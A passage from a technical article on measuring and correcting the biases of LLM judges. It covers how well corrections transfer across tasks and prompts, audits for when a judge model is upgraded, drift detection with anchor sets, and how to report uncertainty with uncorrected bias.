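The borrowed correction removes roughly half the error in each subject. It removes no more than that in law mainly because Mistral's specificity was only 34% there, compared with 57% in mathematics. For Qwen's accuracy in law, the corrected estimate of 52% is closer to the truth than the uncorrected 70%, but it is still 21 points too high. The true accuracy lies well outside any interval calculated from the mathematics labels.

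Norman and colleagues offer broader evidence that a judge's errors depend on the task. They ranked their 21 judges by chance-corrected agreement with the reference labels on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench, a set of pairs with one preferred and one rejected answer. Eleven judges moved by four or more places between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B moved the most, from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench. (The abstract gives the maximum as 14 places, but the results section and rank table give 15.) MiniMax M2.7 went from 17th to 5th. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked in the top four on all three benchmarks.

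Ranks exaggerate small differences in score. On MT-Bench, the chance-corrected scores of all 21 judges lie between 0.38 and 0.51, and the 5th and 16th judges are only 0.03 apart, so Llama's high rank means little. On JudgeBench, the scores range from 0.27 to 0.88, and Llama's low rank reflects a real weakness. The benchmarks also measure different things, since MT-Bench records which answer experts preferred and JudgeBench records which answer is correct.

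The size of the errors matters more for a correction than the rank. If a judge picks between two answers and errs equally often in both directions, J is twice its accuracy minus 1. The table applies this rough rule to two of the judges.

| Judge | Accuracy, MT-Bench | J | Accuracy, JudgeBench | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.68 | 66.4% | 0.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.70 | 95.6% | 0.91 |

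Llama and Claude have similar values of J on MT-Bench but not on JudgeBench. If an evaluated model's true lead on JudgeBench were 10 points, the measured lead would be 3.3 points with Llama as judge and 9.1 with Claude. Dividing these by the values of J from MT-Bench would give 4.8 and 13.1 points, so the correction would be too small for Llama and too large for Claude.

### One cue, nine benchmarks

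Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, measured how the effect of a single bias varies by subject. They added irrelevant cues to answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks and recorded how much a judge's score changed on a 1-to-10 scale. The breakdown by benchmark covers only Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old judge. Each value is an average over 500 pairs, with a standard error of about 0.07.

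| Cue added to the answer | Mean change | Smallest value | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note that most reviewers found it unhelpful | −1.56 | −2.46 (CommonsenseQA) | −1.03 (PubMedQA) |
| Note that the author is, for example, an extremist | −0.94 | −2.03 (BBQ) | −0.55 (GSM8K) |
| Plausible academic citation | +0.02 | −0.16 (SocialMaze) | +0.21 (PubMedQA) |
| A few extra phrases with no new content | +0.16 | +0.04 (GSM8K) | +0.32 (GPQA) |

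Adding 1.56 points to every answer with the bad review would leave answers to the common-sense questions 0.90 points too low and the medical answers 0.53 points too high. A citation seems to help medical answers and harm answers about social reasoning, so its average effect of almost zero is misleading.

Length bias is the most encouraging case. Subtracting the average effect of 0.16 from each padded answer's score would leave an error of at most 0.16 on any of the nine benchmarks. But the padding was light, and longer additions might have larger and less uniform effects.

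It is also hard to guess whether a cue will raise or lower scores. Telling the judge that most reviewers had found an answer helpful lowered the answer's score on all nine benchmarks, by 0.18 to 0.78 points. An effect measured on one judge doesn't apply to another, either. Across all the cues meant to lower scores, the average drop was 0.85 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.36 for GPT-4.1.

The same paper tests transfer, though for a detector of biased scores rather than a correction. Xu and colleagues used the judge's internal activations to predict whether a cue would lower a score by at least one point. They trained the predictors on six benchmarks and tested them, without refitting, on three others. They measured the probability that a predictor would rank a random affected score as more likely to be affected than a random unaffected one, so guessing gives 0.5. A simple linear predictor scored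 0.85 on familiar benchmarks and 0.82 on new ones, while a more flexible one scored 0.93 and 0.75.

Flexible corrections may carry the same risk, because a method's advantage on familiar data can come from patterns that exist only there. Morandi tested the neural network only on more answers of the kind used to fit it. Even the linear predictor's good result does not mean its output could serve as a correction, because it ranks answers by risk without estimating how many points each has lost. All seven types of cue also appeared in both the training and the test data.

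### A stricter prompt

The wording of the prompt can shift a judge's scores far more than most of the biases studied in this field do. When Xu and colleagues instructed their judges to score strictly, the average score for unaltered answers fell from about 8.5 to about 5.5. An offset estimated with the lenient prompt would therefore be wrong by about three points with the strict one.

The judges lowered scores for unfavourable cues much more than they raised them for favourable ones, with either prompt and with or without step-by-step reasoning. A user could therefore expect a bias to keep its general pattern after a prompt change, but would need to estimate its size again. Even the pattern can change, as GPT-4o's length bias did when Soumik combined a rubric with step-by-step reasoning.

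Most published bias measurements come from one or a few prompts. Norman and colleagues used a single comparison template and warn that rewording the rubric, including a reference answer or telling the judge to reason could each change the biases. Their position-bias values therefore apply to each judge as used with that template.

Changing the judge's temperature can also make a correction inaccurate. Norman and colleagues cite earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. If random noise flips each verdict with the same probability, 70% agreement between runs corresponds to a flip probability of 18%. That would reduce J from 0.6 to 0.38, and a correction that still divided by 0.6 would recover less than two thirds of a real gap. The error rates therefore need to be measured again if a judge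 is calibrated at temperature 0 and then run at temperature 1, even with an identical prompt.

### A method that works on five datasets

The best recent results for a general correction come from *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026). Its method, CaLLM, corrects a judge's confidence that one answer is better than another. For example, if the judge is 70% confident in the first answer when it is longer, but people choose it only 60% of the time in those cases, CaLLM lowers the confidence to about 60%. Statisticians call this *multicalibration* because the corrected confidence has to match people's choices within many groups of comparisons at once.

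The user does not have to list the groups. CaLLM receives the judge's confidence and a numerical summary of how the two texts differ, and a learning algorithm searches for combinations of these inputs where the judge is consistently overconfident or underconfident. Because people's choices are the reference, the method should not correct any preference for length that people share with the judge.

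The researchers tested CaLLM on five datasets, using Meta's open-weight model Muse-Glimmer-30B as the judge. The datasets ranged in size from 709 comparisons (MT-Bench) to 73,900 (a collection of safety-related prompts). CaLLM reduced the calibration error related to position by a median of 64%, to length by 60%, and to model family by 46%. The best of the other methods achieved 36%, 22% and 31%. Agreement with the reference labels rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points.

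Giving the algorithm information about which answer came first, which was longer, and which came from the judge's own model family helped further. On votes from Chatbot Arena, for example, the remaining position error fell from 3.7% to 2.5%. With a second judge, Qwen 2.5 7B, the drop was larger, from 6.8% to 2.4%.

None of these experiments tests whether a fitted correction works on another dataset or with new evaluated models. The researchers divided each dataset into five parts, fitted CaLLM on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this for every part, dataset and judge. They kept all comparisons of the same prompt together, so the test prompts were new. But the test answers came from the same dataset and mostly from the same evaluated models, and the same judge had supplied scores for the fitting. The results show that the method works in several settings when users refit it for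 each one. It is still unknown whether a correction fitted on Arena votes would help on MT-Bench, or with a model that joined the Arena later.

Refitting also takes a lot of labels. The four fifths of the Arena data used for fitting is about 43,000 votes. On MT-Bench, with only about 570 comparisons for fitting, CaLLM left a position error of 13.4% and a family error of 11.9%. The paper's theoretical guarantees weaken for small groups, and they apply to comparisons drawn from the same source as the calibration data.

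### Holding out a whole model or task

A transfer test should imitate how the correction will be used, so the user should set aside all answers from one evaluated model or one task. Setting aside random answers is not enough, because they share their tasks, prompts and evaluated models with the rest.

1. Estimate the correction from the remaining models or tasks, and fix every detail of it, including the judge's prompt and settings.
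2. Apply it without changes to the judge's verdicts on the held-out answers.
3. Collect human labels for a random sample of those answers.
4. Subtract the human result from the corrected score. This difference is the transfer error, and its uncertainty has to include both sets of labels.
5. Compare the transfer error with the error of the raw score, since an imperfect correction can still be an improvement.

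A user who wants to compare models should do the same for the gaps between their scores. As the law results showed, a correction can fail for scores without failing for gaps, and vice versa.

The test needs many labels. Suppose a user has 200 labels on model A from the opening example and collects 200 on model B. The transfer error is 6.7 points, but its standard uncertainty is about 7 points because dividing by J also magnifies the noise in the verdicts and in A's error rates. The test would therefore usually miss the error. To detect it four times out of five, the user would need about 1,700 labels on each model.

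An interval that includes zero is therefore a weak reason to trust a transfer. It is better to check whether the whole interval lies within the error the user can accept. Even if the judge had identical error rates on both models, narrowing the interval to plus or minus 3 points would take about 3,000 labels for each model. With that many labels for B, the user could estimate B's accuracy to within 1.6 points without the judge.

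For a single new model, then, the labels are better spent on scoring the model directly, with PPI++ if the judge is good enough. A transfer test pays off when many models will follow. A user with 200 labels on each of eight models can hold out each model in turn and correct it with the error rates from the other seven. If the eight transfer errors have a standard deviation of 6 points, and label noise alone would produce 5, the real variation between models is about:

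√(6² − 5²) ≈ 3.3 points

This is a rough estimate of how far off the correction could be for a ninth model, beyond the uncertainty from the labels. It assumes that the ninth model resembles the first eight. A model with a new style of answer, such as far longer explanations, may not resemble them and should have its own labels.

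## Rechecking the correction when the judge model is replaced

A correction can go out of date when the judge model is replaced, even if the tasks, the prompt and the evaluated models stay the same. Some users upgrade to get a better judge, and others have to switch because a provider withdraws the old one. Either way, the existing error estimates describe a judge that is no longer in use.

The obvious check is to compare the two versions' average scores. But very different changes can produce the same average.

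### Shifted, reordered and bunched scores

The table shows invented scores for four research proposals. Each of the three possible new versions raises the average by one point, from 5.75 to 6.75.

| Proposal | Old version | New version: every score shifts | New version: order changes | New version: scores bunch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
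| D | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 |

If every score has risen by one point, subtracting one point restores the old scores. If the order has changed, the same subtraction gives A, B, C and D scores of 6, 4, 8 and 5. Their average matches the old one, but each score differs from its old value. With a pass mark of 6, C and D passed under the old version, whereas A and C pass after the adjustment.

A more flexible conversion would not help. An offset, a rising line and percentile matching are all *monotone* maps, meaning a higher input never gives a lower output. In the reordered column, A scores higher than D, so no monotone map can return 4 for A and 8 for D. A lookup table could restore these four scores, but it would be useless for a fifth proposal. In the bunched column, A, C and D all have a 7, so any conversion must give them the same result, although the old version gave them 4, 6 and 8.

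Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe all three changes with one model of a judge:

score = g(w · z + b)

Here z lists the judge's assessments of a proposal on separate criteria, w gives the weight of each criterion, b sets the general level of the scores, and g is an increasing function that turns the total into a score. The scores shift if only b changes and bunch together if g becomes nearly flat.

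If the relative weights change, some proposals change places in the ranking. Suppose one proposal scores 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, and another scores 5 and 8. With weights of 0.7 for soundness and 0.3 for novelty, the first proposal wins 6.8 to 5.9. If the weights are swapped, it loses 5.2 to 7.1. Zhang and Yang prove that when the proposals are varied enough, any change in the relative weights reverses some pairs, so no monotone map can convert one version's scores into the other's.

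A new version of a judge that only labels answers correct or incorrect has its own sensitivity and specificity. Correcting its scores with the old version's rates causes the same kind of error as using rates measured on another evaluated model's answers.

### Three open-weight upgrades

To see which changes occur in practice, Zhang and Yang used a fixed set of 348 research proposals derived from submissions to machine-learning conferences, together with the reviewers' scores and the flaws the reviewers had found. The old and new versions of three judges scored the proposals with the same prompt. The judges are downloadable open-weight models, so the researchers knew exactly which versions they were running. They preregistered the main analyses.

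Forty-eight of the proposals served as *anchors*, a fixed set that every version scores. Twelve were sound, 12 had known flaws and 24 were ordinary submissions. The other 300 formed the wider pool. In the table, a positive change means the new version is more lenient, and SD is standard deviation. Separation is the gap between the average scores of sound and flawed anchors. Rank agreement is Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two sets of scores put the proposals in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

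| | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Gemma 3 → 4 | Mistral-Small 3.1 → 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change on anchors (SD) | +0.31 | −0.30 | +0.65 |
| Change on wider pool (SD) | +0.33 | −0.11 | +0.45 |
| Separation (SD) | 1.88 → 3.17 | 1.00 → 3.92 | 0.73 → 0.24 |
| Rank agreement, old with new | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Rank agreement, old version run twice | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Rank agreement, new version run twice | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

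The newer Qwen judge was clearly more lenient on both the anchors and the pool, although people often assume that newer judges are stricter. The newer Gemma judge was stricter on the anchors, but the direction of its change on the pool is uncertain because the interval ran from 0.26 SD stricter to 0.03 SD more lenient.

Differences in knowledge do not explain much of these gaps. When the researchers gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same list of facts about each proposal, the gap shrank by only 0.06 SD, and the interval included zero. The researchers deliberately left criticism out of the lists, so an expert's notes might have had more effect.

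Qwen's upgrade comes closest to a pure shift. The two versions ranked the proposals almost as similarly as two runs of either version did. The upgrade changed about 12 percentage points more of the top 30% of proposals than a repeat run did. For Gemma, the difference was 35 points.

Gemma's average also combines shifts in opposite directions. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.80 SD on the third of proposals that reviewers had scored lowest, but more lenient by 0.20 SD on the middle third and by 0.43 SD on the highest. Zhang and Yang treat this change of sign as evidence that the order of the proposals changed. It is weak evidence on its own, because stretching the scale would also lower the scores of weak proposals and raise those of strong ones without changing their order. The low rank agreement is stronger evidence.

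The reordering was probably an improvement. Gemma 4's scores correlated at 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness scores, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges. Converting its scores back to Gemma 3's would make them less accurate.

### What a straight line leaves behind

Zhang and Yang then used the whole pool to fit a straight line from the old scores to the new ones. If the versions had differed only by a constant offset and a scale factor, the line would have removed all the item-level differences except noise. It reduced the standard deviation of those differences from 1.14 points to 1.06 for Qwen and from 1.33 to 1.29 for Gemma, a reduction of less than 8% in both cases.

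The remaining differences between versions have different causes for Qwen and Gemma. The researchers scored the pool a second time and correlated each proposal's gap between versions across the two runs. For Qwen, the correlation was only 0.25, so about three quarters of the variation in the gaps was noise, which averaging repeated scores would reduce. For Gemma, the correlation was 0.81, which means that the new version consistently scored particular proposals differently, and averaging would not remove those differences.

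### A judge that gave almost everything the same score

The new version of Mistral gave 93% of the proposals in the pool the same score, so its average is misleading when it suggests that the model became more lenient. The model still wrote comments specific to each proposal, and when the researchers asked it only to list defects, it found more in the flawed anchors than in the sound ones. But it no longer turned those assessments into different scores.

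Changing the temperature made no difference. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning raised the standard deviation of the new version's scores on the anchors from 0.31 to 0.53, still below the old version's 0.94. The old version was not a good judge of these proposals either, since its rank agreement between two runs was only 0.34.

The same upgrade had a different effect on code review. On 48 pieces of Python code, half of them with an inserted bug, the new Mistral was 0.79 SD more lenient than the old one but separated correct from faulty code almost as well (1.50 SD, compared with 1.66). Its most common score made up 31% of its scores. Qwen, which had clearly shifted on proposals, showed no detectable shift on code. An upgrade therefore needs a separate check for each task.

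### An audit before the switch

Zhang and Yang propose that the user audit the new version on the anchors before it scores anything important. The audit takes about 200 calls and consists of three checks, in this order.

1. *Have the scores bunched?* If more than half of them have the same value, or the separation is below 0.30 SD, the user should not deploy the new version.
2. *Has the order changed?* If the versions agree with each other less well than each agrees with itself, the user should rescore the old items or keep the old version.
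3. *Have scores crossed the pass mark?* If more than 10% of the anchors have a different pass-or-fail result, the user should calibrate the scores on the anchors.

The thresholds are conventions that the researchers formalised after seeing much of the data on the three upgrades. They then applied the separation and pass-mark thresholds, unchanged, to a switch from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. On the anchors, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SD stricter but still separated sound from flawed proposals well (3.11 SD, compared with 3.52). Six of the 48 anchors (12.5%) had a different result at a pass mark of 6, so the rule called for calibration. It also called for calibration after a switch from DeepSeek's V4 Flash to V4 Pro, which was 0.42 SD more lenient.

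The researchers also had both GPT versions score 220 proposals from the pool. GPT-5.5 was stricter by 0.73 SD, and 33% of the pass-or-fail results differed. A monotone curve fitted on the anchors cut this to 19%, or about 42 proposals. The curve could not improve the choice of the top 30%, because it left the order unchanged. The two versions differed in 27% of their top-30% selections, but some of this is noise, since two runs of GPT-5.5 differed in 18%.

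This test did not use the check on order, which would have given a different answer. On the anchors, rank agreement between single runs of the two GPT versions was 0.85, lower than the 0.89 and 0.92 between repeat runs of each version. Taken literally, the rule requires rescoring here and also for Qwen, which Zhang and Yang classify as mainly a shift. A user who wants to keep calibration as an option has to decide in advance how much extra reordering is acceptable.

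The choice of anchors also matters, because the anchors understated the change for GPT and overstated it for Gemma. Six changed results out of 48 are compatible with a true share of about 6% to 25%, so the anchors alone could not show whether the share was above 10%. Zhang and Yang recommend checking such borderline cases on a larger sample.

Anchors can also fail if they cover too little of the scale. Gemma 3 scored all its anchors between 6 and 8, and a line fitted to 24 of them had a slope of 2.5. Applying this line to other proposals increased the average gap from 0.06 to 0.74 SD.

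### Five upgrades of essay judges

Sunkavalli's audit of essays graded from 0 to 1,000 included five pairs of older and newer judges. The last column shows how far the judge's average score was from the human average before and after the upgrade. Rounding accounts for the one-point discrepancies.

| Upgrade | Change in average score | Difference from human average |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 | −101 → −56 |
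| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 | −56 → −189 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 | −127 → −147 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 | −148 → −23 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | +30 → −40 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain. One Sonnet upgrade moved the scores towards the human average, and the next moved them much further away.

Sunkavalli predicted that severity could change while agreement with human scores stayed the same. This prediction failed in four of the five cases when agreement was measured by quadratically weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, for example, kappa fell from 0.36 to 0.25, although the correlation, which does not measure severity, hardly changed.

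If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, its scores for the same essays would have fallen by 133 points. Calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays reduced this false decline to 0.1 points on average. The remaining error varied from one calibration to another with a standard deviation of 6.6 points, so about 95% of schools would see a false change of no more than 13 points in either direction.

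An error that small implies that both versions were calibrated on the same essays. For a simple offset, the human scores then cancel:

(human − new) − (human − old) = old − new

Scoring the same essays with both versions is therefore enough to put the versions on the same scale. Human labels are still needed to measure how far either version is from human judgment.

Detecting a change takes fewer essays than correcting it precisely. When Sunkavalli scored the same 20 essays with both versions, a paired test detected each of the four larger changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point change in Opus took about 100 essays. If the difference between versions has a standard deviation of 50 points across essays, the average of 20 differences has a standard error of about 11 points, so a change of 19 is hard to distinguish from noise. With 100 essays, the standard error falls to 5 points.

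### A repaired mean and a wrong verdict

In both studies, the direction of a change was unpredictable. Of the ten upgrades they cover, five raised the average score and five lowered it, though Gemma's direction is uncertain. In both, a user could often correct the average with a modest set of anchors, but many individual scores remained different.

In the Sonnet upgrade, the calibration error of 6.6 points with 100 essays implies that the difference between versions varies from essay to essay with a standard deviation of about 66 points. Adding 133 points to every new score restores the average but leaves this variation. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, an essay that the old version scored at 650 would get a corrected score below a pass mark of 600 about one time in five.

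A different result is not necessarily worse. Zhang and Yang calibrated the old version's scores to match the new version's, so their 19% measures disagreement between versions, not error. Sunkavalli calibrated to human scores and still found large errors in individual scores. To know whether a changed verdict is an improvement, the user needs a reference label for that item.

### Replacing a pairwise judge

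Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, replaced judges on three sets of pairwise comparisons and one set of single answers. They compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7.

Only the step from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B brought a statistically robust gain in accuracy, for example from 46% to 62% on LLMBar. No MiniMax release differed significantly in accuracy from the one before it on any pairwise benchmark, and the largest difference was 2.2 percentage points. On PandaLM, another pairwise benchmark, Qwen3 32B was no more accurate than the 1.7B version (77% compared with 78%).

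The old correction may no longer work even if the new judge is about as accurate as the old one. A new version can fix about as many verdicts as it spoils, as GPT-4o's combined prompt did, and those changes could mostly affect one evaluated model.

Biases also changed with the judge. On LLMBar, swapping the order of the answers flipped 32% of Qwen3 1.7B's verdicts and between 12% and 15% of those from the MiniMax releases. A measure of preference for padded answers was 0.55 for Qwen and about 0.13 for MiniMax. A length correction estimated on the small Qwen would therefore be far too large for MiniMax.

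The software around the judge can also make its bias appear to change when it hasn't. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues recorded a vote for answer A whenever the program could not read a judge's first verdict. If a new version of the judge formats its verdicts in a way that the program cannot read, a rule like this would make the judge appear to suddenly prefer the first position. Users should therefore record how many verdicts the program failed to read.

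### Did the judge change, or the product?

So far, we have assumed that the user knows the judge has changed. But a company that monitors a chatbot may notice only that the chatbot's average score has fallen, and not know whether the chatbot has got worse or the provider has changed the judge.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses anchors with human labels to distinguish a change in the judge from a change in the chatbot. The current judge keeps scoring randomly chosen anchors between ordinary answers. A worse chatbot cannot affect the anchors, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels changes, the judge must have changed.

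Li looks for this change with a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and, at each new anchor score, bets that the gap has moved. If it hasn't, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching 100 dollars, which raises an alarm, is at most 1%. Five scoring criteria with two directions each require ten gamblers, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 10%, however long the monitoring continues.

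Repeating a 5% test does not keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. Even 27 independent tests would give a 75% chance of at least one false alarm. In Li's experiment, a rolling test applied after every anchor score raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed, compared with 3% for the betting method.

A second monitor tracks the chatbot's own scores. If it raises an alarm, the procedure waits for a fixed number of further answers, called the guard window. The verdict is "judge" if the monitor on the anchors raises an alarm before the window ends, and "system" (the chatbot) if it doesn't.

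Li tested this on two real changes to a judge, with 200 anchors and one anchor score for every five answers. A switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash raised most scores slightly, by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The anchors detected the switch in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors and one anchor score for every 20 answers, the detection rate fell to 7% for both. The method never attributed the change to the chatbot in these runs, but this was partly guaranteed because the main monitor reacts only to falling scores, and the switch raised most of them.

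A stricter prompt is a harder test because it lowers the scores. With a guard window of 300 answers, the method correctly identified the judge as the source of the change in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in all 120 on summaries. With a window of 50 answers, it did so in only 91 of the chatbot runs. If the anchors are too slow, the main monitor raises its alarm first and the method wrongly attributes the change to the chatbot.

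In half of these runs, both the judge and the chatbot had changed. The method returns "judge" in that case too, so a real decline in the chatbot stays hidden until someone recalibrates the judge and checks again.

Fixed anchors also miss changes in what users ask. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, point out that an unchanged judge can agree less with people when it scores new kinds of conversation. Its scores on the old anchors would stay the same, so whoever runs the judge also needs human labels on some recent answers.

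### A routine for replacing the judge

Using a dated version name instead of a general name such as "latest" prevents some unannounced changes, but it doesn't guarantee identical results. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) sent a commercial judge the same requests a day apart. Agreement between the two sets of rankings was 0.78, although their plan required 0.99.

In a further experiment, agreement was almost the same within a day (0.805) as between days (0.800), so most of the variation was noise, not gradual change. Many of the candidates were nearly equal in quality, which makes rankings especially unstable. Zhu and Zhang found similar instability at four providers, and none of the technical details the providers returned with each response predicted it. A user therefore needs to run the same version repeatedly before blaming an upgrade for a difference.

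The following routine combines the methods in this section.

1. **Pin the version.** Use a dated version name and record the prompt, the settings and every verdict. With an open-weight judge, keep a copy of the model.
2. **Keep an anchor set.** Include items from each task that cover the whole range of quality, with human labels. About 24 were enough for a working judge in Zhang and Yang's tests, but detecting a small change can take 100 or more.
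3. **Score the anchors before the old version disappears.** Run each version at least twice. Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable halfway through Sunkavalli's study, and it refused all 12 of the fixed essays that served as a regular check.
4. **Classify the change.** Check for bunched scores first, then for reordering beyond the noise between repeat runs, and only then for a shift in the average. For correct-or-incorrect verdicts, estimate the new sensitivity and specificity instead.
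5. **Act on the result.** If the scores have only shifted, recalibrate. If the order has changed, rescore all the old items that will be compared with new ones, then calibrate the new version against the human labels. If the scores have bunched, withhold the new version and try another prompt or judge.

Rescoring everything can be expensive, and rescoring only some items may be enough when only the best ones matter. In a simulation with Qwen, Zhang and Yang rescored between 80 and 150 proposals and estimated the new scores of the others. This recovered 90% to 94% of the new judge version's top 30%, compared with 78% without calibration. The simulation measured agreement with the new version, and that agreement is useful only if the new version is the better judge.

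## Deciding whether to correct, widen the uncertainty or reject the judge

A user who has calibrated a judge and checked the calibration can do one of three things with a biased score.

- Correct it, if human labels give a good estimate of the bias, and the answers, prompt and judge version match those of the calibration.
- Leave it uncorrected and widen the interval, if the user can put a limit on the bias but doesn't know its size well, or cannot change the published score.
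- Reject the judge, if J is near zero, its scores have bunched, or the correction has failed its transfer test. The user then needs another judge or has to rely on human labels alone.

### A correction smaller than its own uncertainty

In the running example, the judge accepted 72% of 1,000 unlabelled answers. On 200 labelled answers, its acceptance rate was 2 percentage points higher than people's. It disagreed with people on 32 of the 200, so the estimated bias has a standard uncertainty of 2.8 points. The true bias could easily be zero or 6 points.

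Skipping such a correction can give a slightly more accurate score. If the bias really is 2 points, the raw score has a typical error of 2.5 points, compared with 2.7 for the PPI++ estimate. Epidemiologists have met the same problem. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler cites a 2003 analysis by Matthias Greiner, which showed that the Rogan–Gladen estimate can have a larger mean squared error than the uncorrected one.

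But the user doesn't know that the bias is 2 points, and 200 labels aren't enough to rule out a bias of 6. Anyone who leaves the score at 0.72 therefore has to widen its uncertainty interval.

### Reporting a score with the bias still in it

If nobody fully understands the cause of a bias, or the bias isn't repeatable, NIST recommends reporting the measurement uncorrected and adjusting the uncertainty. Eurachem, a network for measurement quality in analytical chemistry, lists three options for a significant uncorrected bias: take no action, report the bias separately, or include it in the uncertainty of the result.

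The GUM covers uncorrected bias only briefly, in an appendix. *Guidelines for Expressing the Uncertainty of Measurement Results Containing Uncorrected Bias* (Phillips, Eberhardt and Parry, 1997) extends that treatment to factories. One of its examples is a manufacturer whose position indicators all read about 0.5% too high. Customers need an accuracy of only 1%, so correcting every indicator isn't worth the cost. The operator of a public benchmark with thousands of old scores may be in a similar position.

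Let δ be the estimated bias, positive if the score is too high, and let U be half the width of the 95% interval that the corrected score would have. The uncorrected score then gets unequal limits:

upwards: U − δ

downwards: U + δ

If either value is negative, Phillips and colleagues replace it with zero.

For plain PPI, the estimated bias δ is 0.02 and the uncertainty U of the corrected score is 0.062. The uncorrected score of 0.72 could therefore be up to 0.042 too low or up to 0.082 too high, which gives an interval from 0.638 to 0.762. The corrected score of 0.70 ± 0.062 has the same interval, so the user gains no precision by leaving the bias in.

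When the bias is large, widening the uncertainty instead of correcting the reading gives a much wider interval. Suppose the kitchen scale that reads 20 g high shows 520 g. After correction, the 95% interval runs from about 493 g to 507 g. Without correction, it runs from about 493 g to 520 g, which is about twice as wide.

### Why adding in quadrature can be too optimistic

The formula needs an estimate of δ, but often the user has only a limit, for example that the correction is probably off by no more than 3 points in either direction on a new task.

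Independent random errors partly cancel, so they combine in quadrature (as the root of the sum of their squares). An unknown bias shifts every repeat of the evaluation the same way, so it doesn't cancel.

Phillips and colleagues calculated how often two widened intervals contain the true value when the bias is twice the standard uncertainty. If the user adds the bias in quadrature to the half-width of a 95% interval, the new interval contains the true value less than 80% of the time. If the user instead adds the bias to the standard uncertainty and then doubles the result, the interval is much wider than necessary and contains the true value nearly 100% of the time.

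If only a limit a on the size of an error is known, EA tells laboratories to treat every value between −a and +a as equally likely, which gives a standard uncertainty of a/√3. This is reasonable on average over many judges whose errors are spread evenly between the limits, but it understates the uncertainty for a judge whose error is close to either limit. The cautious alternative is to widen the interval by the full a on each side.

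### Is the model at least 65% accurate?

Suppose a company will deploy a model only if at least 65% of its answers are correct. EA notes that such decisions follow an agreed rule for taking the uncertainty into account. Here, the whole 95% interval must lie above 0.65. The company should choose the rule before it sees any scores, because a rule based only on the estimate would pass the model in every row below.

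| Method | Human labels | Estimate | Lower limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, uncorrected | 0 | 0.72 ± 0.028 | 0.692 | Pass |
| Rogan–Gladen | 200 | 0.70 ± 0.094 | 0.606 | Fail |
| Human labels alone | 200 | 0.70 ± 0.064 | 0.636 | Fail |
| PPI++ | 200 | 0.70 ± 0.053 | 0.647 | Fail |
| PPI++ | 370 | 0.70 ± 0.040 | 0.660 | Pass |

"Fail" means the evidence doesn't yet show an accuracy above 65%. The model may well be good enough, since the best estimate is 70%.

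The uncorrected score passes only because its interval doesn't account for the bias. PPI++ with 200 labels fails by 0.003, and about 370 labels would narrow its interval enough to pass. Reaching the same precision with human labels alone would take about 500, so using the judge saves roughly 130 labels.

The last row assumes that the estimate stays at 0.70, but new labels will change it. With 370 labels, a model that is truly 70% accurate would pass about 69% of the time. Raising its chance of passing to 80% would take about 490 labels.

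The company also shouldn't collect more labels only because the model narrowly failed on the first 200. A model with a true accuracy of exactly 65% has a 2.5% chance of passing one test by luck. A second test after a failure raises the total chance to somewhere between 2.5% and 5%. The company can avoid this by choosing the number of labels in advance, or by using a method that allows for repeated checks, like the bets Li used to monitor a judge.

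So far, the labelled and unlabelled answers come from the same source. But the company wants to know how the model will do on next month's customer questions, which may differ. Suppose, for illustration, that earlier transfer tests suggest the corrected score could be off by up to 3 points on such questions. The table applies this 3-point error to the PPI++ result with 370 labels.

| How the company adds the 0.03 | Interval | Lower limit |
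|---|---|---|
| In full | ±0.070 | 0.630 |
| In quadrature with the 95% half-width | ±0.050 | 0.650 |
| As a standard uncertainty of 0.03/√3 | ±0.052 | 0.648 |

None of the three rows still shows a pass, although the lower limit in the second is exactly the required 0.65. If the corrected score is 3 points too high, the ±0.050 interval contains the true accuracy only 84% of the time, while the ±0.070 interval contains it 97.5% of the time.

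With the allowance added in full, PPI++ would need an interval of ±0.02 to pass again, which takes about 1,740 labels from the old source. Labelling a random sample of next month's answers instead removes the need for the allowance, so about 370 labels are enough again if the estimate is still 0.70.

### The uncertainty budget

Metrologists list the sources of uncertainty in a table called an uncertainty budget. EA recommends that the table give each quantity's estimate, its standard uncertainty, and its contribution to the uncertainty of the result. Another column gives the sensitivity coefficient, which is how far the result moves when the quantity in that row changes by one unit. In the Rogan–Gladen formula with a J of 0.6, for example, an error of one point in the judge's raw score moves the result by 1.7 points.

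The next table is a simplified budget for the PPI++ result with 370 labels, applied to next month's questions.

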